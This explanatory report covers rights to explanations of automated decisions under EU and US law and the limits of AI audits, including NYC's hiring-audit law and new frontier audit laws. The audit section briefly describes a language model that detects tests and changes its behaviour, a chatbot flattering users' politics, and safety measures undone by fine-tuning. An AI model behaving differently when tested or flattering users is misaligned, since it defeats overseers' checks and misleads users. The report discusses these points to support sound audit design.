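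Requiring data centres to pay grid costs will also improve the information about their electricity demand. Electricity companies plan new lines around the demand that data centres forecast, and a company may exaggerate its plans or apply in several places for a project it will build only once. According to GovBuddy's *SB 886* (2026), regulators must write rules by 1 January 2028 that charge data centres for the transmission upgrades they need. A company that leaves within ten years, or uses far less electricity than it forecast, must pay a fee that should at least cover the lost revenue, which makes exaggeration expensive. The rules apply only to new connections to the high-voltage network from 2027, not to existing sites.

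GovBuddy's *AB 2469* (2026) bars cities from approving a new data centre, or an expansion that raises its peak water use, until the applicant has both supplied the required water information and agreed to pay for pipes, treatment and storage. Officials can still refuse a permit when an applicant meets these conditions. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1168* (2026) is much weaker and only requires regulators to assess ways of making data centres pay a reasonable share of grid costs.

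Other states have tried different methods. In August 2026 the governor of Texas ordered an audit of the electricity, water, cooling and ownership of data centres waiting to connect to the state's grid, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). New York's governor paused certain environmental permits for very large new data centres in July while the state studies their effects. A pause gives companies a reason to supply information quickly, because they cannot build until the study is finished. California's AB 1577, by contrast, specifies no penalty for late reporting.

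## What must people be told about automated decisions, and can they contest them?

A refused loan applicant needs information about her own case, early enough to act on it. Data-centre reports describe a building for officials, and system cards describe a product for buyers, so neither covers her case. EU and US laws both give her some of this information, but they differ in what they cover and who can enforce them.

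### Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 to organisations that handle personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to step in, give their point of view and contest the decision.

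Under Article 15, anyone can ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them. If the organisation makes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the likely consequences. It normally has a month to reply and cannot charge for a first copy.

Under guidelines from EU regulators, a bank can't avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve every refusal as a formality. But an applicant can rarely tell from outside whether the employee gave her case any thought.

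### The dispute over a right to explanation

The GDPR's preamble says that people should be able to obtain an explanation of an automated decision, but the binding articles do not use those words. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the regulation therefore contained no right to an explanation of individual decisions. A preamble guides interpretation without creating duties, and lawmakers had moved the provision on explanation there from a draft of the binding text. Article 15 uses the phrase "logic involved", but they argued that this could only mean a general description of how the system works, because the same phrase appears in the articles on what organisations must tell people when they collect their data, before any decision exists.

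Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied later that year that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, above all to contest the decision. An applicant who learns only that the bank considers income and debts has nothing to contest. They also doubted that a general description differs so much from an individual explanation. A scorecard always gives the same output for the same inputs, so an applicant with the full rules and her own data can work out why she was refused.

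### How the Court of Justice answered

The EU's highest court dealt with the word "solely" first, in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, both companies might have avoided having to explain the score, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender didn't know how the score was calculated.

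The CJEU considered explanations of automated decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as too risky. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that suggested very good credit and said it had weighted certain data about her equally. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this explanation was not enough, but the Vienna authorities refused to enforce the ruling, and she had to sue again.

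The court in Vienna appointed an expert to determine what information the agency had to give her. The expert listed her personal data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to supply scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

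The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system works and of its result. Even when the system is complex, the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it could be enough to say how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the customer's good score did not match the refusal.

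Selbst and Powles were thus closer to the court's eventual view. The words "actually applied" also matter for banks that use post-hoc explanation tools, because a letter that misdescribes the model would breach the duty even if it were readable. The court did not say how to test an explanation's accuracy, and the applicant cannot test it with only her own data.

A company that claims a trade secret, or says that answering would reveal other people's data, must show the disputed material to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the applicant may see. The Court of Justice rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. Case-by-case review is a sensible form of tiered access, but it is slow. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years after the customer's first victory, and the case then went back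 to Vienna.

EU lawmakers may loosen Article 22 of the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it. The EU's July 2026 amendment of the AI Act did not include this change. Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, has already relaxed its version to let companies automate most significant decisions if they provide safeguards.

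### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 86* gives affected people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer about the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies to most systems on the Act's high-risk list, which includes credit assessment, when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be solely automated, so the right also applies when a loan officer treats an AI-generated credit score as one consideration among several.

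It is not entirely clear when Article 86 takes effect. In the amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act applies generally from 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the provisions postponed to 2 December 2027. But Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A bank could argue that none of its systems is legally high-risk until those rules apply. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to a list that already exists. The applicant's reading seems better, because lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 by name, but a cautious lawyer would not promise her an explanation before December 2027.

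Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it may add little for borrowers. A separate EU directive on consumer credit, whose rules are due to apply from 20 November 2026, will let borrowers ask for human intervention and a clear explanation whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing. Article 86 should matter more in areas such as recruitment, education and welfare.

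### Reasons for credit refusals in the United States

The United States has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but its credit rules are older than the GDPR and in one respect more generous. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It may not say only that she failed to reach the required score. The duty covers both human and automated decisions. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relied on a credit report must also name the agency that supplied it and tell her that she can get a free copy and dispute errors.

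The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator of consumer lending, said in 2022 and 2023 that lenders using complex models must still give accurate and specific reasons. Federal enforcement has since weakened. In April 2025 the bureau told staff to halve examinations, and that November it proposed to stop applying the credit law to policies that disadvantage a group unintentionally. The law still requires lenders to give reasons. Applicants can sue for their losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages, and states can also act. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general, who alleged that its automated lending disadvantaged some groups and that it gave refused applicants inaccurate reasons.

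### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI in 2024, but it never took effect. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued in April 2026. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement that applies from 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). It also drops the requirement for impact assessments.

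Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. It applies if a system's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, a much lower threshold than a decision based "solely" on automation. Deployers must tell people in advance that they use such a system. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, they must describe in plain language the decision and the system's part in it. The person can then ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of data it used. They can also have factual errors corrected and, where "commercially reasonable", have the decision reviewed by a trained person with the authority to overrule the system.

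Colorado's 2024 law would have required deployers to give their reasons, but its replacement does not expressly do so. The attorney general must write more detailed rules by 1 January 2027, and these could narrow the gap. Lenders in Colorado still owe applicants reasons under federal law, but a rejected tenant or student may learn only that software scored her. The new law also excludes technology used for fraud prevention, so it might not cover a model like the one in the Dutch benefits affair.

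Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation that can be corrected before suing. People can still sue under existing discrimination laws, and the new law cancels contract terms that would let a developer or deployer shift its own liability for discrimination to the other.

### California's rules on discipline and dismissal

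California has gone further for employees. Governor Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). He had vetoed a different version a year earlier. The new duties start on 1 July 2027, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026).

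California employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. No other US state has such a ban (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). If an employer relies primarily on a system, a person must corroborate its output. The employer must tell the employee about the system when announcing the decision and, if she asks, describe what data about her was used. Employers also may not use a system to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights and then punish them for it.

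A warehouse worker dismissed for low productivity could therefore discover that the system had counted her medical leave as idle time. But an employer could avoid the notice and review duties by claiming that the system was only one input among many, and the worker would have trouble proving otherwise. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill partly because it found the definitions too broad. WilmerHale reports that state officials, not individual workers, can enforce it.

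### Two letters to the same applicant

In the loan example, the bank refused the applicant because its scorecard counted another woman's debts against her. Suppose the amounts in her file are in euros for an EU bank and in dollars for an American one. An EU bank that answered her Article 15 request properly might write:

> Your score was 540 and we require 600. An automated scorecard calculated your score from your income (€30,000), time in your current job (six years) and debts (€8,000, reported by a credit agency). With everything else unchanged, you would have reached 600 with debts of €2,000 or an income of €45,000. You may contest the decision, give us your views and ask a member of staff to review it.

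An American bank that refuses someone credit must first choose its principal reasons. Under the official commentary on the federal rules, it may do this by comparing the applicant with people who just passed. Suppose those who just passed typically earn $40,000, have been in their jobs for five years and owe $5,000.

| | Her points | Typical points at the cut-off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 120 | 160 | −40 |
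| Years in job | 60 | 50 | +10 |
| Debts | −80 | −50 | −30 |

The bank would list income first and debts second:

> We cannot approve your application, mainly because your income is too low for the amount of credit you requested and your obligations are too high relative to your income. We used a report from the credit agency named below, which did not make this decision. You may request a free copy of the report within 60 days and dispute any inaccurate information with the agency.

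The EU letter lets her find the error at once, because it gives the amount of debt. The American letter gives her a clue, since she knows she has no debts, but she has to order the credit report to see what went wrong. She might not bother if she accepts the first reason, that her income is too low. But the American bank has to give or offer reasons with every refusal, while under the GDPR the EU bank can wait until she asks.

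Only the EU letter would help someone with real debts to plan, because it gives the amount she would have to repay. Federal commentary does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant.

She couldn't prove discrimination from either letter, because one refusal doesn't show how the bank treats similar men. US rules generally forbid lenders from asking about an applicant's sex or race except for mortgages and a few other purposes, so the bank may lack the data to check. In the EU, other people's scores could help, but a regulator or court would have to see them first.

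### When no realistic change is enough

An accurate letter can still leave an applicant with nothing useful to do. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2019), Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu defined recourse more narrowly than lawyers do, as a person's ability to get a different result from a fixed model by changing inputs she can control. Their program searches for the action *a* that minimises

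cost(a), subject to f(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x).

Here x is the person's current data, f is the model, and A(x) is the set of changes she can make, which might include repaying a debt but not becoming younger. For models based on weighted sums, the program either finds the easiest action or proves that none exists.

Suppose a 22-year-old earns £20,000, has just started her job and owes nothing. Her score is 440 + 80 + 0 − 0 = 520. If she can realistically expect a rise of £2,000 and one more year in the job, she can gain 8 + 10 = 18 points and reach 538, so she can't reach 600 within the year. A counterfactual search without limits would return a doubled income, which would bring her score to 600 but isn't a change she can realistically make.

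Before using a model, a lender can run this check on all its applicants to find out how many the model would reject whatever they did. Those applicants would gain nothing from advice and need a human review or a different product. Ustun and colleagues also showed that recourse can be harder to obtain for a group that the training data underrepresents, such as young adults. A lack of recourse does not prove that a model is unfair, since a recent bankruptcy may be a good reason to refuse a loan for several years.

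### How many people contest decisions?

Lenders rarely publish how many people ask for explanations, so the best figures on appeals come from American health insurance, where both people and software refuse claims. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, found that patients appealed fewer than 1% of the in-network claims refused by insurers on the federal marketplace in 2023. Insurers reversed 44% of the refusals patients appealed. In Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's insurance for older people, insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of those refusals, and 81.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly.

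Multiplying the two Medicare Advantage figures shows that appeals overturned only about 9.6% of all refusals. Refusals that nobody appealed may have been wrong less often, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Even so, a success rate above 80% suggests that many people with good cases never appealed.

Credit reports show a similar pattern. In a 2012 US Federal Trade Commission study, 1,001 people checked their reports with help from researchers, which most people do not have. About a quarter found and disputed a potentially important error, and about a fifth of all participants got a correction. For 5%, the correction was large enough to qualify them for cheaper credit.

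People who ask for an explanation may not get a useful one. In 2022, Jacob Dexe and colleagues reported that when customers in five European countries asked their home insurers how automated systems set their premiums, the replies varied widely in how much they explained. The study predates the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, which should have raised the standard for such explanations.

### Rights that need time and money

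Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in 2017 that an individual right to an explanation could give people a false sense of protection, because most lack the time, money and expertise to use it. They have to know that a model scored them, find out whom to ask, wait for an answer, understand it and then argue with an organisation that employs lawyers. Someone who was refused emergency benefits may have to do all this while struggling to pay rent. The Robodebt scheme placed a similar burden on people who no longer had their old payslips. If confident and well-off people make most of the complaints, an organisation may correct their cases and keep using the faulty model on everyone else.

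The appeal figures support this objection, and the best reply is to let people complain together. The GDPR allows non-profit groups to act on behalf of individuals, and EU countries can let them act without being asked. SyRI was a Dutch government system that combined personal data to flag possible welfare and tax fraud. In 2020 a coalition of Dutch civil-rights groups and a trade union defeated it in court without any claimant having to prove that it had wrongly flagged them. The court in The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked.

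Collective support can also help people exercise their individual rights. In 2023, drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud won a ruling from the Amsterdam appeal court with support from a union and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange. The court found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in the dismissals, so the drivers had a right to information about the automated decisions. An organisation that gathers data from many drivers can also look for patterns that no single driver could see.

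A public enforcer can act for everyone without waiting for complaints, but it needs staff. Colorado's legislature budgeted $46,190 for the attorney general's department to implement its new law in the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. Campaign groups also have limited money and tend to choose cases that affect many people. They are unlikely to take up the case of a woman whose file contains a stranger's debts. She still needs a letter that shows the error and a bank employee who can correct it.

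## What can an audit establish?

An appeal can correct one decision, but it takes an audit to find out whether a system treats a whole group unfairly, or whether a developer tested a model as thoroughly as it claimed. How much an audit can establish depends on who carries it out, what they examine and how much access they have.

An organisation's own staff can audit a system before launch and may be able to see everything they ask for, but they answer to managers who want the launch to go ahead. A hired contractor is more independent, though the client usually decides what the contractor examines and who sees the report. A regulator, a state auditor or a university researcher can reach an unwelcome conclusion without the organisation's approval, but they often have the least access unless a law compels the organisation to open its records.

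An audit can examine a model, a product or an organisation. In the loan example, a model audit might test how often the vendor's credit model wrongly predicts that women will default. A product audit would cover everything between the application form and the letter, including the bank's cut-off of 600 and the credit file with another woman's debts in it. An audit of the organisation would check whether the bank had made someone responsible for correcting errors, and whether that person did so. The bank could pass the model audit and still wrongly refuse the applicant, because the error was in her credit file.

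### Queries, internals and documents

Outside auditors of commercial AI systems have mostly had query (or "black-box") access, which lets them submit inputs of their choice and study the outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares this with two fuller kinds of access. White-box access lets auditors inspect a model's weights and internal activity, and train the model further. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, code, training data, details of how people use the system, and the developer's own test results.

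| Access | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | That a given input produces a harmful output; whether changing an applicant's recorded sex changes her score | That no harmful output exists; how much energy or water the system uses |
| The model's internals | Which internal patterns affect an output; whether further training revives an ability the developer tried to remove | Where the training data came from; how a deployer uses the model |
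| Documents, data and staff | What the developer's own tests found; whether it followed its own procedures | How the model behaves in cases nobody has tested |

Query access still has advantages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that every audit should include it, because it produces concrete evidence about the specific system and works whatever is inside the model. The paper also says the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, which is too strong because a system can behave differently when tested. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. A language model that detects a test might also change its behaviour, even if nobody designed it to.

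Queries are much better at finding faults than at ruling them out. One harmful output proves that the system can produce it. But if an auditor runs n random tests and sees no failure, the true failure rate p could still be as high as the value that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

at the usual 95% level of confidence. The answer is roughly 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, the system might therefore still fail 3 times in 10,000, or 300 times in a million uses. Even that limit holds only if the tests resemble real use, and someone who wants to misuse a system will search for the rare inputs that random tests miss.

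Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them and leave the underlying flaw in place. An auditor who can only query a product also can't test its parts separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked it. If only the filter blocked it, someone who steals the model and runs it without the filter might get an answer.

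Auditors who can see inside a model have more ways to look for evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor who can only query the chatbot can only collect conversations in which it didn't flatter the user this way. Access to the internals also lets the auditor check whether the model's activity differs between users who have revealed conservative views and those who have revealed liberal ones. If no program can use that activity to distinguish the two groups, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to their politics. This would be stronger evidence than a collection of harmless conversations, but not proof, because such methods are still imperfect.

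Data and documents help auditors trace a problem to its source. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful material and images of child abuse that others had overlooked. Auditors who know what a developer has already tested can also focus on what remains untested.

Developers object that fuller access could leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can run their programs on the developer's own servers without copying the weights, or work on site under confidentiality agreements. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. Employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because rival companies regularly try to recruit them. These are good answers to most of the worry about leaks, although nobody has yet built a remote system that is both flexible enough for thorough audits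 and fully secure. An audit report should state what access the auditors had, because "no problems found" means little to a reader who doesn't know what they could examine.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City was the first place to make audits of commercial AI systems compulsory. *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) covers automated tools that employers use to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer using such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. A table of how many people of each sex and race applied and advanced is enough for the audit, so the auditor does not have to inspect the tool or even query it.

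From that table, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group.

Suppose a tool advances 100 of 200 men and 54 of 150 women. The selection rates are 50% and 36%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.36 ÷ 0.50 = 0.72. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.72 has complied with the law and can keep using the tool, although it may face a claim under other discrimination laws.

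The ratio of 0.72 shows that women advanced less often than men. If the tool were equally likely to advance both, a gap this large among this many applicants would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. A small employer whose tool advanced 10 of 20 men and 5 of 14 women would have almost the same ratio, 0.71, but chance could easily explain it. Neither ratio reveals the cause. The tool may have penalised career breaks irrelevant to the job, or fewer of the women may have held a licence the job requires. An auditor would need the applications and the tool itself to find out.

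A good ratio can also hide unequal outcomes. Some tools score people instead of selecting them, and the law bases the ratio for these tools on the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and half of each group score above the median, so the ratio is a perfect 1. If the ten highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those ten, no woman gets an interview.

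### What the posted audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all the audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. The city keeps no central list, so the search took hundreds of hours. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8.

The data behind the ratios were often poor. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing, and several audits lacked this information for far more people than they had it for. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference the missing people could make. If x applicants did not state their sex, and all of them were women, the women's selection rate would lie between

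selected women ÷ (women who applied + x)

and

(selected women + x) ÷ (women who applied + x).

In the example above, suppose another 50 applicants left the question blank. If all 50 were women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 54 ÷ 200 = 27%. If all 50 advanced, it would be 104 ÷ 200 = 52%. With the men's rate still at 50%, the impact ratio could be from 0.54 to 1.04, so the published 0.72 would not establish whether women advanced at a lower rate than men.

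When Gerchick and colleagues did this for the real audits, the lower limit fell below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the figure would be 28%, which is still too high to treat the published ratios as precise.

An employer may also post an audit that contains little or none of its own data. The law lets auditors pool results from several employers that use the same tool, even though each employer may set its own cut-off. When real data is too scarce, auditors may use test data, as they did in 16% of the reports. Some auditors gave invented applicants random scores, which cannot show how the tool scores real people. The audits also cover only sex and race, so a tool that rejected older or disabled applicants could still have excellent ratios.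 Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and these are often Indigenous applicants.

One auditing firm announced whether each tool had "passed", and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that firm in which a tool had failed. An applicant who reads that a tool "passed" could easily take this as proof that it is fair.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

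Few employers post an audit. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. The students found audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Among the 267 employers that had vacancies in New York at the time, they found only 14 audits and 12 notices.

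These figures can't show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. As Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out, companies largely decide for themselves whether they meet that test. Two employers could use the same software, and only the one that gives the score more weight would need an audit. An employer that posts nothing on its website may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, may have sent its notices by email, or may be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

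Employers also have a reason to hide a bad result. Posting a ratio below 0.8 would give a claimant evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost much more than the fine. The fine is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covers and then declined to publish the results. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues studied were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Selective publication would explain the difference, though Wright and colleagues could not prove it.

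Gerchick and colleagues' 53% is consistent with the nine ratios out of 386. One audit can contain dozens of ratios and counts towards the 53% if just one of them is low, and their collection was larger and covered a different year. Either way, the published audits are a poor guide to how the tools treat applicants in general, because nobody knows what the unpublished ones contain.

### The comptroller's check on the city

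The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement and called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem in 32 companies' posted audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff phoned the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department.

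City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which could have supplied the expertise they lacked. Both reviews started from audits that companies had posted, so neither could identify an employer that had wrongly decided it was exempt. The department accepted most of the recommendations, including that it handle complaints better and, where appropriate, interview employers and have them demonstrate their tools.

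Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that a new commissioner, Sam Levine, has made algorithmic decision-making one of the department's priorities, and that the department has more money, more staff and a new research division. But even a better-run department would be enforcing a law that sets no pass mark and lets employers decide for themselves whether they fall under its definition. A public register of audits and a requirement that employers explain any exemption they claim would make offenders much easier to find.

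### Outside auditors for frontier developers

In 2026, several American states turned to auditing the developers of the most capable models. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from transparency, the basis of California's SB 53, to independent verification.

Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large frontier developers must have an outside audit every year from 2028. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, auditors must be independent, must see unredacted material and may not accept fees that depend on the result. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins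 growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* explains that only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

California and Virginia have focused on who may act as an auditor. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that advised lawmakers on the bills, describes their laws. Under California's SB 813, a state agency is to bring together working groups that will set standards for organisations that verify AI systems. Its companion, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors and bars unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 only orders a legislative commission to study licensing and recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

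These laws could correct two of New York's mistakes. An Illinois auditor will see far more than a table of outcomes, and a Californian developer will be able to check that its auditor is registered. But an audit of whether a company follows its safety procedures mainly examines the organisation, so an auditor could confirm that a developer ran every promised test without learning whether the tests would catch a dangerous model. The laws also target catastrophes, so they will do little for job seekers or borrowers.

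### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

The EU's AI Act requires something closer to a self-audit from certain deployers. Under Article 27, public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe how they will use it, for how long and how often, whom it is likely to affect, how it could harm them, how staff will oversee it, and what they will do if that harm occurs, including arrangements for complaints.

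The duty applies from 2 December 2027. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has published a draft template and will take comments until 15 January 2027. Once the template is final, deployers must use it and notify the national authority of the results. They must also update the assessment if relevant facts change.

In the loan example, completing the template would lead the bank to consider what happens when the credit agency supplies the wrong person's debts, which a model audit might miss. When describing its complaints procedure, the bank might also notice that its staff refer applicants to the vendor and the vendor refers them back. However, the bank writes the assessment itself, and no outsider has to test its answers before the bank starts using the model. If the authorities only file the forms, deployers may learn to write reassuring answers.

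The rules for developers have the same weakness. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including test results and how much computing a developer used.

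### Standards, fees and changing systems

An auditor without an agreed standard has to decide what counts as good enough. According to Transparency Coalition, the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk in the United States comes from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology, and it is voluntary. Even a precise rule leaves room for disagreement. The impact ratio compares each group with the most selected one, so it cannot exceed 1, yet Gerchick and colleagues found a ratio above 1 in 54% of the audits, mostly because auditors had chosen different groups for comparison. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who are auditors themselves, list the law's metrics, its narrow demographic coverage and the reliability of the data among the things other cities should improve on in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*.

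The company under audit usually pays the auditor, who may hope for another contract. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues measured how this arrangement affected pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

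Illinois's ban on audit fees that depend on the result solves only part of this problem, because a developer that chooses its own auditor can still replace a strict one. The Gujarat arrangement would be harder to set up for frontier models, because few people have the skills to audit them and some of those people have worked for the developers. Still, a state could keep the power to assign auditors and could repeat a sample of their tests.

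An audit also goes out of date when the system changes. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell whether a hiring tool had changed between its 2023 and 2024 audits, because the reports gave no version number. Casper and colleagues note that further training a foundation model on a few harmful examples can almost entirely undo its safety measures. A company that adapts an audited model may therefore remove the property the auditor checked. Audit reports should name the version they cover, and a major change should require a new audit even if the next annual audit is not yet due.

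### Researchers whom nobody invited

Some useful audits come from people the company did not hire, such as the ProPublica reporters who examined COMPAS. They can choose their own questions and publish the answers, but they may face legal trouble. Many websites forbid fake accounts and automated data collection, which researchers often need to compare how a system treats different people. In 2020 a federal court in Washington ruled in the case of academics who wanted to create fake profiles on job sites to test for discrimination. It held that breaking a website's terms of service would not by itself be a crime under the main US anti-hacking law.

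That ruling did not stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI developers promise not to sue or suspend people who test their systems in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find.

Registration of auditors could create a new problem if California interpreted AB 1405's ban broadly, because the ban might then cover a university team that publishes an unpaid test of a chatbot. A sensible rule would limit who can sell or sign legally required audits without restricting independent research.

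### How far the comparison with accounting holds

Supporters of compulsory AI audits often compare them with financial audits. Large companies pay accounting firms to check their accounts, and investors rely on the result. Transparency Coalition argues that an auditor's reputation keeps it honest, and cites Arthur Andersen, the firm that collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. But the threat to Andersen's reputation did not prevent the fraud. In 2000, Andersen earned more from Enron for consulting and other work than for the audit. In 2002, Congress created a public board to set standards for auditors and inspect their work, and restricted the other services they could sell to the companies they audit. AI auditing has no equivalent board yet, and California's register is only a first step towards one.

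Financial accounts are also easier to audit than AI models. A company's accounts describe a period that has ended, and an auditor can compare them with bank statements and the records of customers and suppliers. A model's auditor has to judge how it will respond to inputs that nobody has tried. Financial auditors can add up errors in money and judge whether the total is large enough to mislead an investor, but a biased refusal, a leaked secret and a cyberattack have no common unit. Investors can also sell their shares after a bad audit, while a job seeker who reads that a hiring tool has a ratio of 0.72 may still need the job.

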